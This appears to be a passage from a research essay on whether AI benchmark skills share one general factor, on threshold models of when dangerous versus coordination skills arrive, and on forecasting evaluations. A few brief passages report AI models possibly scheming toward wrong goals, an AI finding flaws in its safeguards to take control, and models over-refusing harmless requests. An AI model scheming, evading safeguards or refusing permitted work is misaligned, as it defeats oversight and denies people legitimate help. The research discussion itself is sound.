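Replacing the average with three separate factors raised the figure from 77% to 81%. Squared error on standardised scores fell by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks individually, and the average gain on the other eight benchmarks was slightly larger. A single index therefore misses some real structure, but that structure is not specific to economic tasks.

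The gain appeared with two linear methods, but with two methods based on decision trees, the single average did better on all four economic benchmarks. The linear result is more credible because the tree methods were less accurate overall and 96 models is a small sample for them. Even so, the gain is a small improvement on an index that already works well.

When Zhu extracted three factors from the date-adjusted scores, all four economic benchmarks and a harder test of command-line work grouped together. This grouping resembles the second component in Epoch AI's data, which also gave positive weight to agentic tasks. Zhu treats it as exploratory because parallel analysis supported only one factor and the three factors correlated at up to 0.72.

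### Comparing models within shorter periods

Krakauer both subtracted a trend and analysed each period separately. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of his five benchmarks. Removing a straight-line trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. The first component was still far larger than chance would produce.

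The first component's share fell from 92% to 64% in his analysis of separate periods, which also covers the months in between.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, then began to specialise. The last period starts with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that these models pulled ahead on hard mathematics and science without a matching gain in general knowledge.

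This remains a conjecture, because four models on four benchmarks are too few for a statistical test, as Krakauer acknowledges. The first period is also about twice as long as the second, which by itself raises the correlation, as in the worked example. By late 2024 the best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, so more of the remaining variation was noise.

The decline is still plausible because Wang found a similar result, and the 92% is also informative. Progress was slower in 2023, so a trend over thirteen months would produce little correlation by itself. Size is more likely to contribute to the correlation, since the early models range from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.

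Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 48 were usable. They compared pairs of benchmarks meant to measure the same thing with pairs meant to measure different things. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests. The findings held when the team separately analyzed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, which makes it less likely that release date alone explains the overlap. Size could still explain much of it, because the open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

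In the same data, pooling models did not make all tests correlate. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, recognise unsafe text or avoid social bias often had correlations near or below zero with other tests of the same kind. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Release date creates a correlation only between skills that improve from one generation of models to the next. If newer models did not steadily get better at bargaining, for example, release date would not create a high correlation between a bargaining test and other tests.

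### Release date also carries real progress

Removing the date trend can also remove real differences in ability. Newer models have better training data, better algorithms and more post-training, all of which make them more capable. If the trend is the growth of a single underlying ability, removing the trend removes part of that ability.

In the school example, adjusting for age is clearly right for the correlation between shoe size and vocabulary. It is less clearly right for vocabulary and reading comprehension, because older children have spent more years reading, which improved both. The adjustment would remove the effect of those extra years of reading along with everything else that comes with age.

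Zhu writes of the study's own method that the part of the scores that follows the calendar "contains real progress". The raw correlation includes the whole common trend as evidence of a shared ability, while the adjusted correlation excludes it. For Krakauer's five benchmarks, the two figures are 0.82 and 0.71. Scores and dates cannot show where between them the right answer lies, because a common ability that grows over time would produce the same trend as many separate skills that improve at the same pace.

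### Which comparison matters for sequencing

The pooled correlation helps predict what will happen if developers continue as they have. Next year's models will probably be better than this year's at both forecasting and biology, whatever the reason. But sequencing depends on whether someone can move one skill ahead of the trend, and three years of pooled scores contain little information about that.

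To test whether models that are unusually good at forecasting are also unusually good at weapons-relevant biology, researchers need to compare models with similar release dates and similar general capability. Zhu similarly advises companies choosing between current models to compare those within one release window. For sequencing, matching release dates isn't enough, since the three versions of GPT-5.6 came out on the same day and still differ by 5 ECI points. Partial correlation adjusts for the remaining differences by holding general capability fixed.

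The spread among such models matters as much as the correlation. In the worked example, a model one standard deviation above average at a skill is 5 points ahead, which equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year. This lead is the same whether an analyst pools three years of models and reports a correlation of 0.85 or pools six months and reports 0.14.

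## Why skills rise together: one ability, shared ingredients, or effort on every front

Adjusting for model size and release date weakens the correlation between skills but doesn't remove it. The remaining correlation could come from a single ability, shared ingredients, or developers working on every skill at once. Whether a developer can raise one skill alone depends on which of these explains it.

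### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI, in the post where it identified the Claude profile in benchmark scores, describes two extreme explanations for why skills rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each has to be improved separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of them.

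AI research has produced both specialised and general systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, mostly from unfiltered web pages, yet overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Epoch AI counts the Claude profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and did not invest similarly in advanced mathematics, where its models were not exceptional. Developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence, because they would need less of this data if training on one task improved all the others. But the spending isn't conclusive, because companies might also find that the data helps with many other tasks.

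Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual that no model has trained for, and checking whether its scores still follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training and so can't tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make exceptions look more common than they are.

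In the contingent world, developers pay for gains on each benchmark separately, so progress would narrow if investment slowed. A bargaining skill that few customers ask for would lag behind, but a funder could pay to improve it without also improving a weapons skill. In the deep world, both skills would improve without special funding.

Many explanations lie between a single general ability and separate effort on every skill. Krakauer points out that language models share an architecture (the transformer), a training objective and much of the same internet text. A company that improves its training text or buys more computing power could therefore raise many skills at once, even if those skills are distinct. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects a common efficiency at processing information or only achievement, like that of a student who has studied every subject.

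### Three explanations from human testing

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. Krakauer separates "psychometric *g*", the statistical dimension that factor analysis finds, from "psychological *g*", a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly. Charles Spearman believed in such a capacity and thought of it as mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations behind psychometric *g* could arise without one. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation that doesn't require one, called mutualism.

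Simple versions of all three theories can produce the same correlation. The examples below use 0.69, close to the median correlation of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories.

**Spearman's single ability** is the one-factor model of factor analysis, so two tests that each have a loading of 0.83 on the common ability correlate at 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69. Training that raises the common ability raises both scores equally, while training that raises only the part specific to one test doesn't change the other score. Spearman's theory therefore allows narrow improvement. The deep world adds the claim that developers can't raise the specific parts.

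**Thomson's overlapping samples.** Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 69 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 0.69 × 69 = 47.6 abilities. If a score is the sum of the abilities the test uses, and each ability has a variance of 1, the covariance of two scores is the number of shared abilities and the variance of each score is 69. The correlation is 47.6 / 69 = 0.69, even though no general ability exists. Twelve such tests would all share only about one of the 100 abilities.

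Supporters of a real *g* can point to the finding, cited by Krakauer, that *g* scores correlate above 0.95 across sets of mental tests built independently by different researchers. Thomson's account can explain this too. In the example, the total scores on two separate sets of twelve tests would correlate at about 0.96, because each set draws on nearly all the small abilities.

If training raises all 69 abilities behind one test by the same amount, an average second test gains 69% as much. Tests that share more abilities with the first gain more. Transfer between two tasks can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose a broad task uses 80 abilities and a narrow task uses 20 of those 80. Practice on the broad task improves every ability the narrow task needs, but practice on the narrow task improves only a quarter of those the broad task needs.

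**Mutualism.** Skills may begin unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches more words. For two skills, the levels they finally reach are

x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁,

where K is the level a skill would reach by itself and M is the strength of the help. Solving the two equations gives

x₁ = (K₁ + M·K₂) / (1 − M²),

and the same for x₂ with the subscripts swapped. Each skill's final level now depends partly on the other's K, so the skills correlate even if K₁ and K₂ do not. If K₁ and K₂ vary equally, the correlation is 2M / (1 + M²), which is 0.69 when M is 0.4. Raising K₁ by one point raises the first skill by 1.19 points and the second by 0.48, or 40% as much.

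The contingent world has the same equation as Spearman's theory, with the developer's total effort in place of the common ability. A company that works harder on everything gets higher scores on everything, so nobody can tell from a table of scores whether the cause is effort or a real general ability. The two explanations predict different results only when somebody trains one skill and leaves the rest alone.

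| Explanation | Correlation between two skills | Gain on the untrained skill, relative to the trained one |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, and training can raise only that | 0.69 | 100% |
| Overlapping small abilities | 0.69 | 69% on average, more for similar skills |
| Mutualism | 0.69 | 40%, once the second skill has had time to grow |
| Separate effort on each skill | 0.69 | 0% |

These percentages come from idealised cases, and a real model may combine all four. Mutualism is also easy to miss in an AI experiment, because if a model trains briefly on skill A and is immediately tested on skill B, it has had no chance to improve at B. A better check would be to train the model on B afterwards and see whether it learns faster than a model that never trained on A.

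### Training on one domain and testing on others

Since 2025 several teams have run roughly this experiment, using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one category of puzzle and tested them on others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) compared the effects of training on mathematics and on code. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on one of four domains at a time. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find examples that disprove mathematical statements.

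| Trained on | Result in that domain | Result elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | From 9.6% to 36.9% | Puzzles from 1.5% to 3.9%, logic from 22.3% to 25.9% | *When Domains Interact* |
| Games | Still poor | Algebra up 21.8%, cognition puzzles up 13.1% | *REASONING GYM* |
| Mathematics | Large improvement | Puzzles better, coding often worse | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
| Code | Improvement | Most other tests better if the model could already follow instructions, mixed if not | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
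| Counterexamples | From 23% to 46% in real analysis, a branch of mathematics | Better on four standard mathematics benchmarks | *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* |

The science result looks closest to the contingent world. Science gained 27.3 points, while the untrained domains, puzzles and logic, gained 2.3 and 3.6, or about 8% and 13% as much. But the science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. A model that starts at 9.6% is probably failing to give a usable answer most of the time. If only the 12 points above guessing count as a gain in science, the shares rise to about 19% and 30%. These figures are rough, because points on different tests are not strictly comparable, but they are still far below what a single ability would produce.

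In the same experiments, training on other domains could raise the model's scores on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and it helped with science to a lesser degree. But logic and puzzles improved mainly when the model trained on them directly.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found nearly the same division. Mathematics, code and science improved with training on other domains, while logic, simulation and table-based tasks gained little from it. The paper explains this by the large amount of mathematics, code and science in pretraining data, which reinforcement learning on almost any domain helps models use. The easier mathematics and coding tasks benefited most readily, which fits this explanation.

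If so, some apparent transfer between skills comes from learning how to answer questions. A model that trains on science and then does better at mathematics may have already known the mathematics and learned only to work through a problem and state an answer. Training can also lower scores by disrupting how a model presents its answers. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, a base model (one with pretraining only) picked up the rigid format of the code data. It then answered other questions in inconsistent formats, and lost some points because the grading program could not always find its answers.

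The games result fits none of the simple explanations, since the models improved more at algebra than at games. One possible reason is that the games were too hard. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, so a model can improve a lot at a very difficult task before it wins more often, while the same improvement would raise its score on an easier test right away. The gain in algebra would then be weak evidence about how much game-playing and algebra have in common.

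In *REASONING GYM*, training on logic puzzles also improved performance by 13.3% on cognition puzzles and 9.1% on problems about graphs (networks of connected points). These tasks are fairly similar, as are the tests in the counterexample study, where the score doubled even though real analysis made up only 6.7% of the reinforcement-learning data. Both results show that models can learn something more general than the answers to one kind of problem, but neither shows that the gain extends to work as different as negotiating or forecasting an election.

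The experiments fit Thomson's overlapping abilities better than either extreme. Transfer is common but uneven, and *When Domains Interact* describes it as asymmetric, which is consistent with overlap. Training on mathematics can make a model worse at coding, which should not happen in a strictly deep world, where all skills depend on one ability. Training on games can also help with algebra, which is hard to explain in a strictly contingent world, where skills rise together only because developers work on all of them. There is less evidence for the largest models, whose pretraining is more varied.

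In the cross-domain study that covered tables and simulation, a model trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. A developer can therefore add skills to the same training run without giving up much on the others. That makes training on everything the obvious commercial choice, which helps explain why scores rise together even where transfer between skills is weak.

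### The dispute over conceptual reasoning

All of those experiments used tasks with checkable answers. People who work on AI safety are often more interested in conceptual reasoning, the kind found in philosophy, where no experiment or proof can settle the question. They disagree about whether anyone can or should improve it separately from other skills.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) argues for trying to steer which AI skills come first. The team, from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that whether people deal with AI risks in time depends largely on how early AI can help with that work, relative to when it gains high-risk capabilities. Current training favours tasks with plentiful data and reliable feedback, which leaves models weaker at questions such as how to govern AI. A project update on the funding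 site Manifund also expresses the belief that conceptual research helps many safety applications more than it helps research on AI capabilities.

To measure the skill, Cooper and colleagues combined three tests:

- LMCA, with 60% of the weight, asks models to rate 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions and compares their ratings with those of human experts.
- ACCoRD, with 20%, checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A.
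- DTBench, with 20%, has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it deals with copies of itself.

The index comes close to the unusual benchmark that Epoch AI wanted, and its results are mixed evidence on whether the skill is separate from general capability. Scores have risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, as they would if the skill followed general capability. But at three companies, the model that led on many outside benchmarks was not the company's best on this index. One of them was Anthropic, where Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Fable 5. Its score of 73.6 was the highest of any model, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. A change of order between two models from one company could reflect a small difference, so this is only modest evidence that the skill is separate. Opus 5 also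 supplied the answers to questions that Fable 5 refused, which makes the two models harder to compare.

The critic on the forum LessWrong who opposes speeding up such skills thinks AI research and safety research share the same bottlenecks, so removing them would also help researchers design new architectures and training methods. Faster AI research would then leave less time for slow work, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how companies use their computing power. The critic grants that skill at philosophy alone would probably help AI research less.

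The commenter who compared this work to teaching a model Ainu replies that what the model lacks may be small and specific. While working on a decision theory dataset, the commenter saw older Claude models justify a choice by claiming that 0 is greater than 1, but did not remember them making such mistakes about mathematics elsewhere. A model might be good at mathematics but fail to use it in text about philosophy because training never combined the two. A few examples could fix that without improving the model's mathematics in general.

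The two agree more than this suggests, because the commenter accepts that new training techniques usually spread to other skills. The commenter therefore prefers to make data, such as by recording philosophers' discussions or writing instructions for graders. Researchers at AI companies have often told the commenter that a proposed philosophy dataset is too far from the tasks their customers care about to be much help. The commenter names training models to follow instructions and getting them to reason for longer as exceptions to this pattern of weak transfer.

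The two sides would need different evidence to change their minds. The critic would accept examples of narrow improvement, but only if no general mechanism behind them could also improve other skills. A dataset of Ainu conversations provides a narrow improvement. Whether a general mechanism is behind it depends on whether data collection counts as one, since anyone can collect data on another subject in the same way.

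The commenter names no result that would settle the matter and says the decision to do this work does not depend much on how far training transfers. AI companies already train their models so hard for AI research that accidental gains from philosophy training would add almost nothing. A stronger objection would be evidence that philosophy training gave the companies something they were not about to find anyway. The commenter worries more about skills that would help an AI take control and that companies are not already training, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it.

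Researchers could at least measure the disputed transfer by training one copy of a model on philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then testing both on conceptual reasoning and AI research tasks. If the copy trained on philosophy did much better than the other on conceptual reasoning but almost no better on AI research, the result would favour the commenter's account. Similar gains on both kinds of task would favour the critic's.

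Even if a skill can be improved separately from general capabilities, that does not show that improving it is wise. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the LessWrong writer williawa (2026) considers weakness at conceptual reasoning "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities", and opposes fixing it partly for that reason. In williawa's view, current models already have somewhat wrong goals, and their poor conceptual reasoning does much to keep them from scheming, or pursuing those goals while hiding them. The supporters of improving conceptual reasoning whom williawa answers also consider scheming a more serious drawback than faster AI progress, but they expect better reasoning to speed up safety work more than it speeds up scheming.

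## What a common factor implies about the order in which skills arrive

Even if a single ability explains why AI skills correlate, helpful and dangerous skills need not arrive together, because they can require different levels of that ability. Taller children are better at reaching both the light switch and the top shelf, so the two skills correlate closely, but a growing child reaches the switch years before the shelf. Help with one particular skill can also reverse the order without raising the general ability, as a stool in front of the shelf would for a short child.

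### One ability, two thresholds

Suppose that a single number g describes an AI model's general capability, as the ECI does, and that skill i has a threshold d_i. The probability that the model succeeds at a typical task of that skill is

p_i = σ(k(g − d_i)),

where σ is the logistic function and k is the slope, as in the ECI's formula. A model with g equal to d_i succeeds half the time. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for every benchmark in its index, so that readers can convert an ECI score into expected results on each test.

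These assumptions strongly favor the critics' position, since one ability determines success at everything. The table applies them to five models, with k set to 0.2 and invented thresholds of 178 for the dangerous skill and 185 for the coordination skill. The last column adds a targeted boost of 10 points to the coordination skill in every model, which lowers that skill's effective threshold to 175.

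| General capability | Dangerous skill | Coordination skill | Coordination skill with boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 17% | 5% | 27% |
| 175 | 35% | 12% | 50% |
| 180 | 60% | 27% | 73% |
| 185 | 80% | 50% | 88% |
| 190 | 92% | 73% | 95% |

The models rank the same way in every column, so the rank correlation between the two skills is exactly 1 with or without the boost. The ordinary correlation is 0.96 without the boost and 0.99 with it. But the boost takes every model from being better at the dangerous skill to being better at the coordination skill.

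Correlations don't reflect a boost that every model receives on a test. The boost raises the test's average by the same number of points, and standardising the scores subtracts that average.

Uneven boosts are also hard to spot. Suppose a random half of the models released over three years have the 10-point boost, and general capability rises by 14 points a year. The trend gives each skill a variance of 147, as in the earlier release-date example, and the boost adds 10² / 4 = 25 to the variance of the coordination skill. If the skills differ in no other way, their correlation in ECI points is √(147 / 172), or 0.92, across all three years, but 0.37 among models released within six months of each other.

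### Lead time

Let general capability at the frontier start at g₀ and rise by r points a year, so that it reaches g₀ + rt after t years. Skill i arrives when this equals d_i, at t_i = (d_i − g₀) / r. Subtracting one arrival time from the other gives

lead time = (d₂ − d₁) / r.

The starting level is uncertain, but it doesn't affect the gap between the two skills. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places GPT-6.2 Astra alongside it at the top of the index. Epoch AI's trend line, based on record-setting models up to June, stood at 168 that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Models would reach the dangerous threshold of 178 in about three and a half months counting from the record, or nearly nine counting from the trend line.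 In both cases, the coordination skill follows six months later.

The six-month figure comes from dividing the 7-point gap by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the pace since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speedup to April 2024 and estimated about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, so the estimate of the recent pace does not depend much on the exact starting date.

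With the boost, the coordination skill needs a general level of only 175. It arrives 3/14 of a year, or about 2.6 months, before the dangerous skill. If progress were twice as fast, this lead would shrink to 1.3 months. Such a speedup is plausible. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a November 2026 METR study suggesting that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

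| Points a year | Without the boost | With a 10-point boost | Boost needed for coordination to lead by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Danger leads by 14 months | Coordination leads by 6 months | 10 points |
| 14 | Danger leads by 6 months | Coordination leads by 2.6 months | 14 points |
| 28 | Danger leads by 3 months | Coordination leads by 1.3 months | 21 points |

The pace of progress changes how much time passes between the arrival of the two skills, but not which comes first. In this example, any boost above 7 points reverses the order, however fast AI improves. Faster progress makes the reversal less useful, because people have fewer weeks to use the coordination skill before the dangerous one arrives.

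The formula also assumes smooth progress, but scores jump when companies release new models. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, by 5 points. A similar jump from 174 to 179 would cross 175 and 178 on the same day, eliminating the 2.6-month lead. Leads of a few points therefore depend on lucky release timing as well as on the size of the boost.

### METR's comparison across domains

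The threshold model predicts that skills can improve together for years while staying far apart. METR's time horizons allow a rough test. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates, in which the logarithm of the time horizon corresponds to general capability and the logarithm of the task's length corresponds to the threshold.

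The original horizons covered only software and research tasks. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended them by taking published scores on nine benchmarks and estimating how long people take to do the tasks.

| Domain | Time horizon of the best models | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
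| Operating a computer or website like a human user | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer use equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use lags by 21 to 27 months, which matches METR's own reading of about two years. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 5 ECI points per doubling, the gap is 27 to 33 points, about four times the gap in the invented example, so a 10-point boost would not have brought computer use level with software.

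Self-driving fits less well because it improves at its own pace. Skills that improve at different paces can still correlate perfectly, since standardising also divides by each test's spread, which removes differences in pace. But the lead time between them is no longer constant. A fast-improving skill can overtake a slow one without any boost, and a slow one falls further behind every year.

METR calls the individual results noisy. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Only one of its benchmarks, OSWorld, uses images of the screen. Benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning than performance on real work. The similar growth rates may therefore partly reflect which tasks people turn into benchmarks. None of the nine tests measures forecasting,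 bargaining or weapons-relevant biology. METR listed CVE-Bench, a cyberattack test, and ProtocolQA, a test of biology lab procedures, as future work.

Newer data mostly concern software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, uses 228 tasks instead of 170 and estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If computer use also sped up to the latest pace, its lag behind software would fall from about two years to between 15 and 19 months. These figures depend on the choice of tasks, since the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. METR still relies on the 2025 comparison for other domains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, and warns there that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

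In an independent analysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at four months per doubling. An error that affects two domains equally doesn't change one domain's lead over the other. An error in only one domain would matter little for a two-year lead but could reverse a lead of a few months.

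Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, models could get through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and the lag in computer use would be shorter than the number of doublings suggests.

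In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

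If coordination skills depend heavily on judgement, as advice on a treaty probably does, they would arrive late by default, which makes sequencing harder. Judgement may have a higher threshold but improve at the same pace, like computer use. The delay would then stay constant, and a fixed boost could make up for it. Or judgement may improve more slowly, like self-driving, in which case the delay would keep growing, and so would the boost needed to cancel it. Results from a single date cannot show which is true.

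### Problems with applying the model

Nobody knows the real thresholds for dangerous or coordination skills, and high benchmark scores are not enough to determine them. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. A model can do well on tests of a kind of work and still be well below the threshold for doing that work usefully.

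The order also depends on how reliable a user needs a model to be. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same ECI difficulty but different slopes. Models reach an expected score of 80% on ARC-AGI at an ECI of 152, but on WeirdML at 163. For an expected score of 20%, the order reverses, with WeirdML at 128 and ARC-AGI at 139. Each gap equals about nine months of progress at the current pace.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate could be transformative. Some dangerous skills may resemble the breakthroughs. An attacker who can try a hundred times may benefit from a tool that works one time in five, but a government is unlikely to rely on a treaty adviser that is right that rarely. If so, comparing skills at a 50%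 success rate makes coordination skills, such as treaty advice, look closer to being useful than they are.

A skill also combines abilities with different thresholds. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a job needs every ability in a skill, the hardest one determines when the job becomes possible. OSWorld's developers found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. Fixing one such weakness could make a whole skill arrive earlier, although METR doubts that clicking explains the poor results on WebArena, another computer-use test.

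Delaying a dangerous skill has one advantage over bringing a coordination skill forward. Delay only requires holding back one essential part of the skill, while bringing a skill forward requires improving every part that would otherwise arrive too late.

A boost to one skill may also improve others. In the example, if more than 30% of the 10-point boost carried over to the dangerous skill, that skill would still come first.

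Rival developers complicate the picture further, because the example gave every model the boost at once. In practice, one company might build the coordination tool while another leads on general capability. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about 5 points below Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time, according to Epoch AI. If a developer 5 points behind the leader were the only one to add the 10-point boost, its model would reach 175 when the leader reached 180. The dangerous skill would arrive first, by 2 points or 1.7 months. Rivals also differ in effort, and a company that specialises in security work could bring the dangerous skill forward with a boost of its own. The gap between thresholds, the difference between the boosts and the distance between the developers all enter the sum:

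coordination's lead = (d_danger − d_coord + b_coord − b_danger − distance behind the leader) / r,

where b stands for a boost and the leader is the developer that reaches the dangerous skill first.

Finally, Lewis argues that a point on the ECI need not mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, because curves other than the ECI's logistic one would fit the scores equally well. The scale may also have tilted towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, because newer benchmarks concentrate on those skills. If so, a company that boosted its model's coding would also raise the model's general score, and the boost would look smaller than it was.

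The scores also change as Epoch AI adds data. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 when Lee published *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by November. That 3-point change is as large as the boosted coordination skill's lead in the example.

The order of thresholds is more reliable than the distances between them. Stretching one part of the scale moves the thresholds and the frontier together, so the frontier still crosses the thresholds in the same order. But adding and subtracting points can mislead, because stretching changes distances. For example, a 10-point boost measured on models near 150 may not be worth 10 points near 175. Expressing a boost as months of general progress avoids part of the problem, but only if the pace of progress at the time of measurement holds later.

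### The strong and the weak impossibility claim

Critics who call sequencing impossible can mean two things. The strong claim is that no boost is possible, because anything that improves forecasting or bargaining improves general capability, and with it the dangerous skills, by just as much. The order of arrival would then depend only on the thresholds, which developers could not shift. A high correlation fits this claim but is not evidence for it over the alternative, because the threshold model produces the same correlation with a boost of 10 points as with none.

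One clear case of someone improving one skill without improving the others would refute the strong claim. Differences between leading models already count somewhat against it. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and scored 170 in mathematics, but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167. However, these differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, since Epoch AI's 90% ranges for recent leading models extend roughly 3 points either way, and nobody has shown that the companies produced the differences on purpose.

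The weak claim is that boosts are possible but small compared with the pace of progress. It is harder to refute because it depends on several quantities that nobody has measured together. "Small" can also mean two things. A boost may be too small to close the gap between the thresholds, so the dangerous skill still arrives first, or it may reverse the order but leave too little time to act. If a government needed a year to put a forecasting system to use, the coordination skill in the example would need a boost of 21 points to arrive early enough at the current pace, and 35 points if progress were twice as fast.

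The 4-point advantage in mathematics that Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra equals about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. That could change which of two skills arrives first if their thresholds are close together, but it would close only a small part of the gap METR found between software and computer use.

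## Forecasting skill and general capability

Researchers have measured forecasting more thoroughly than any other coordination skill, so it is the best test case for whether a helpful skill has moved, or could move, ahead of general capability.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gives the example of a 90% forecast of rain:

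- If it rains, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it stays dry, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

A single outcome involves luck. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part, called the excess Brier score, is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when the forecast f equals the true probability q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The second part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. In the real world q is unknown, but in a simulation it can be estimated by running the simulation many times.

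If forecasting follows general capability, a forecasting test should correlate with the ECI about as well as other benchmarks correlate with one another. The median correlation between benchmarks in different categories is 0.68. If there is a separate forecasting skill, models that do unusually well for their ECI on one forecasting test should also do unusually well on others.

### Forecasts in simulated worlds

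Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, asked 24 models to forecast events in three simulated worlds: Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game, here with five computer-controlled civilisations; and Starsim, which simulates an epidemic among 5,000 people. The team ran each world to a chosen point and gave the models a written report of its state and history. They then ran the world forward from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers, so an event that occurred in 300 runs had a true probability of about 30%.

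Mid-range questions concern events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, and rare-event questions concern those at 5% or below. Other questions require a range of values for a quantity such as new infections. The team compared the models with simple baselines, most of them based on what usually happened in the other simulated worlds.

| World | Question | Rank correlation with ECI | Models that beat the baseline |
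|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | Quantities | 0.82 | 11 of 24 |
| Micropolis | Mid-range events | 0.80 | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis | Rare events | 0.75 | 16 of 24 |
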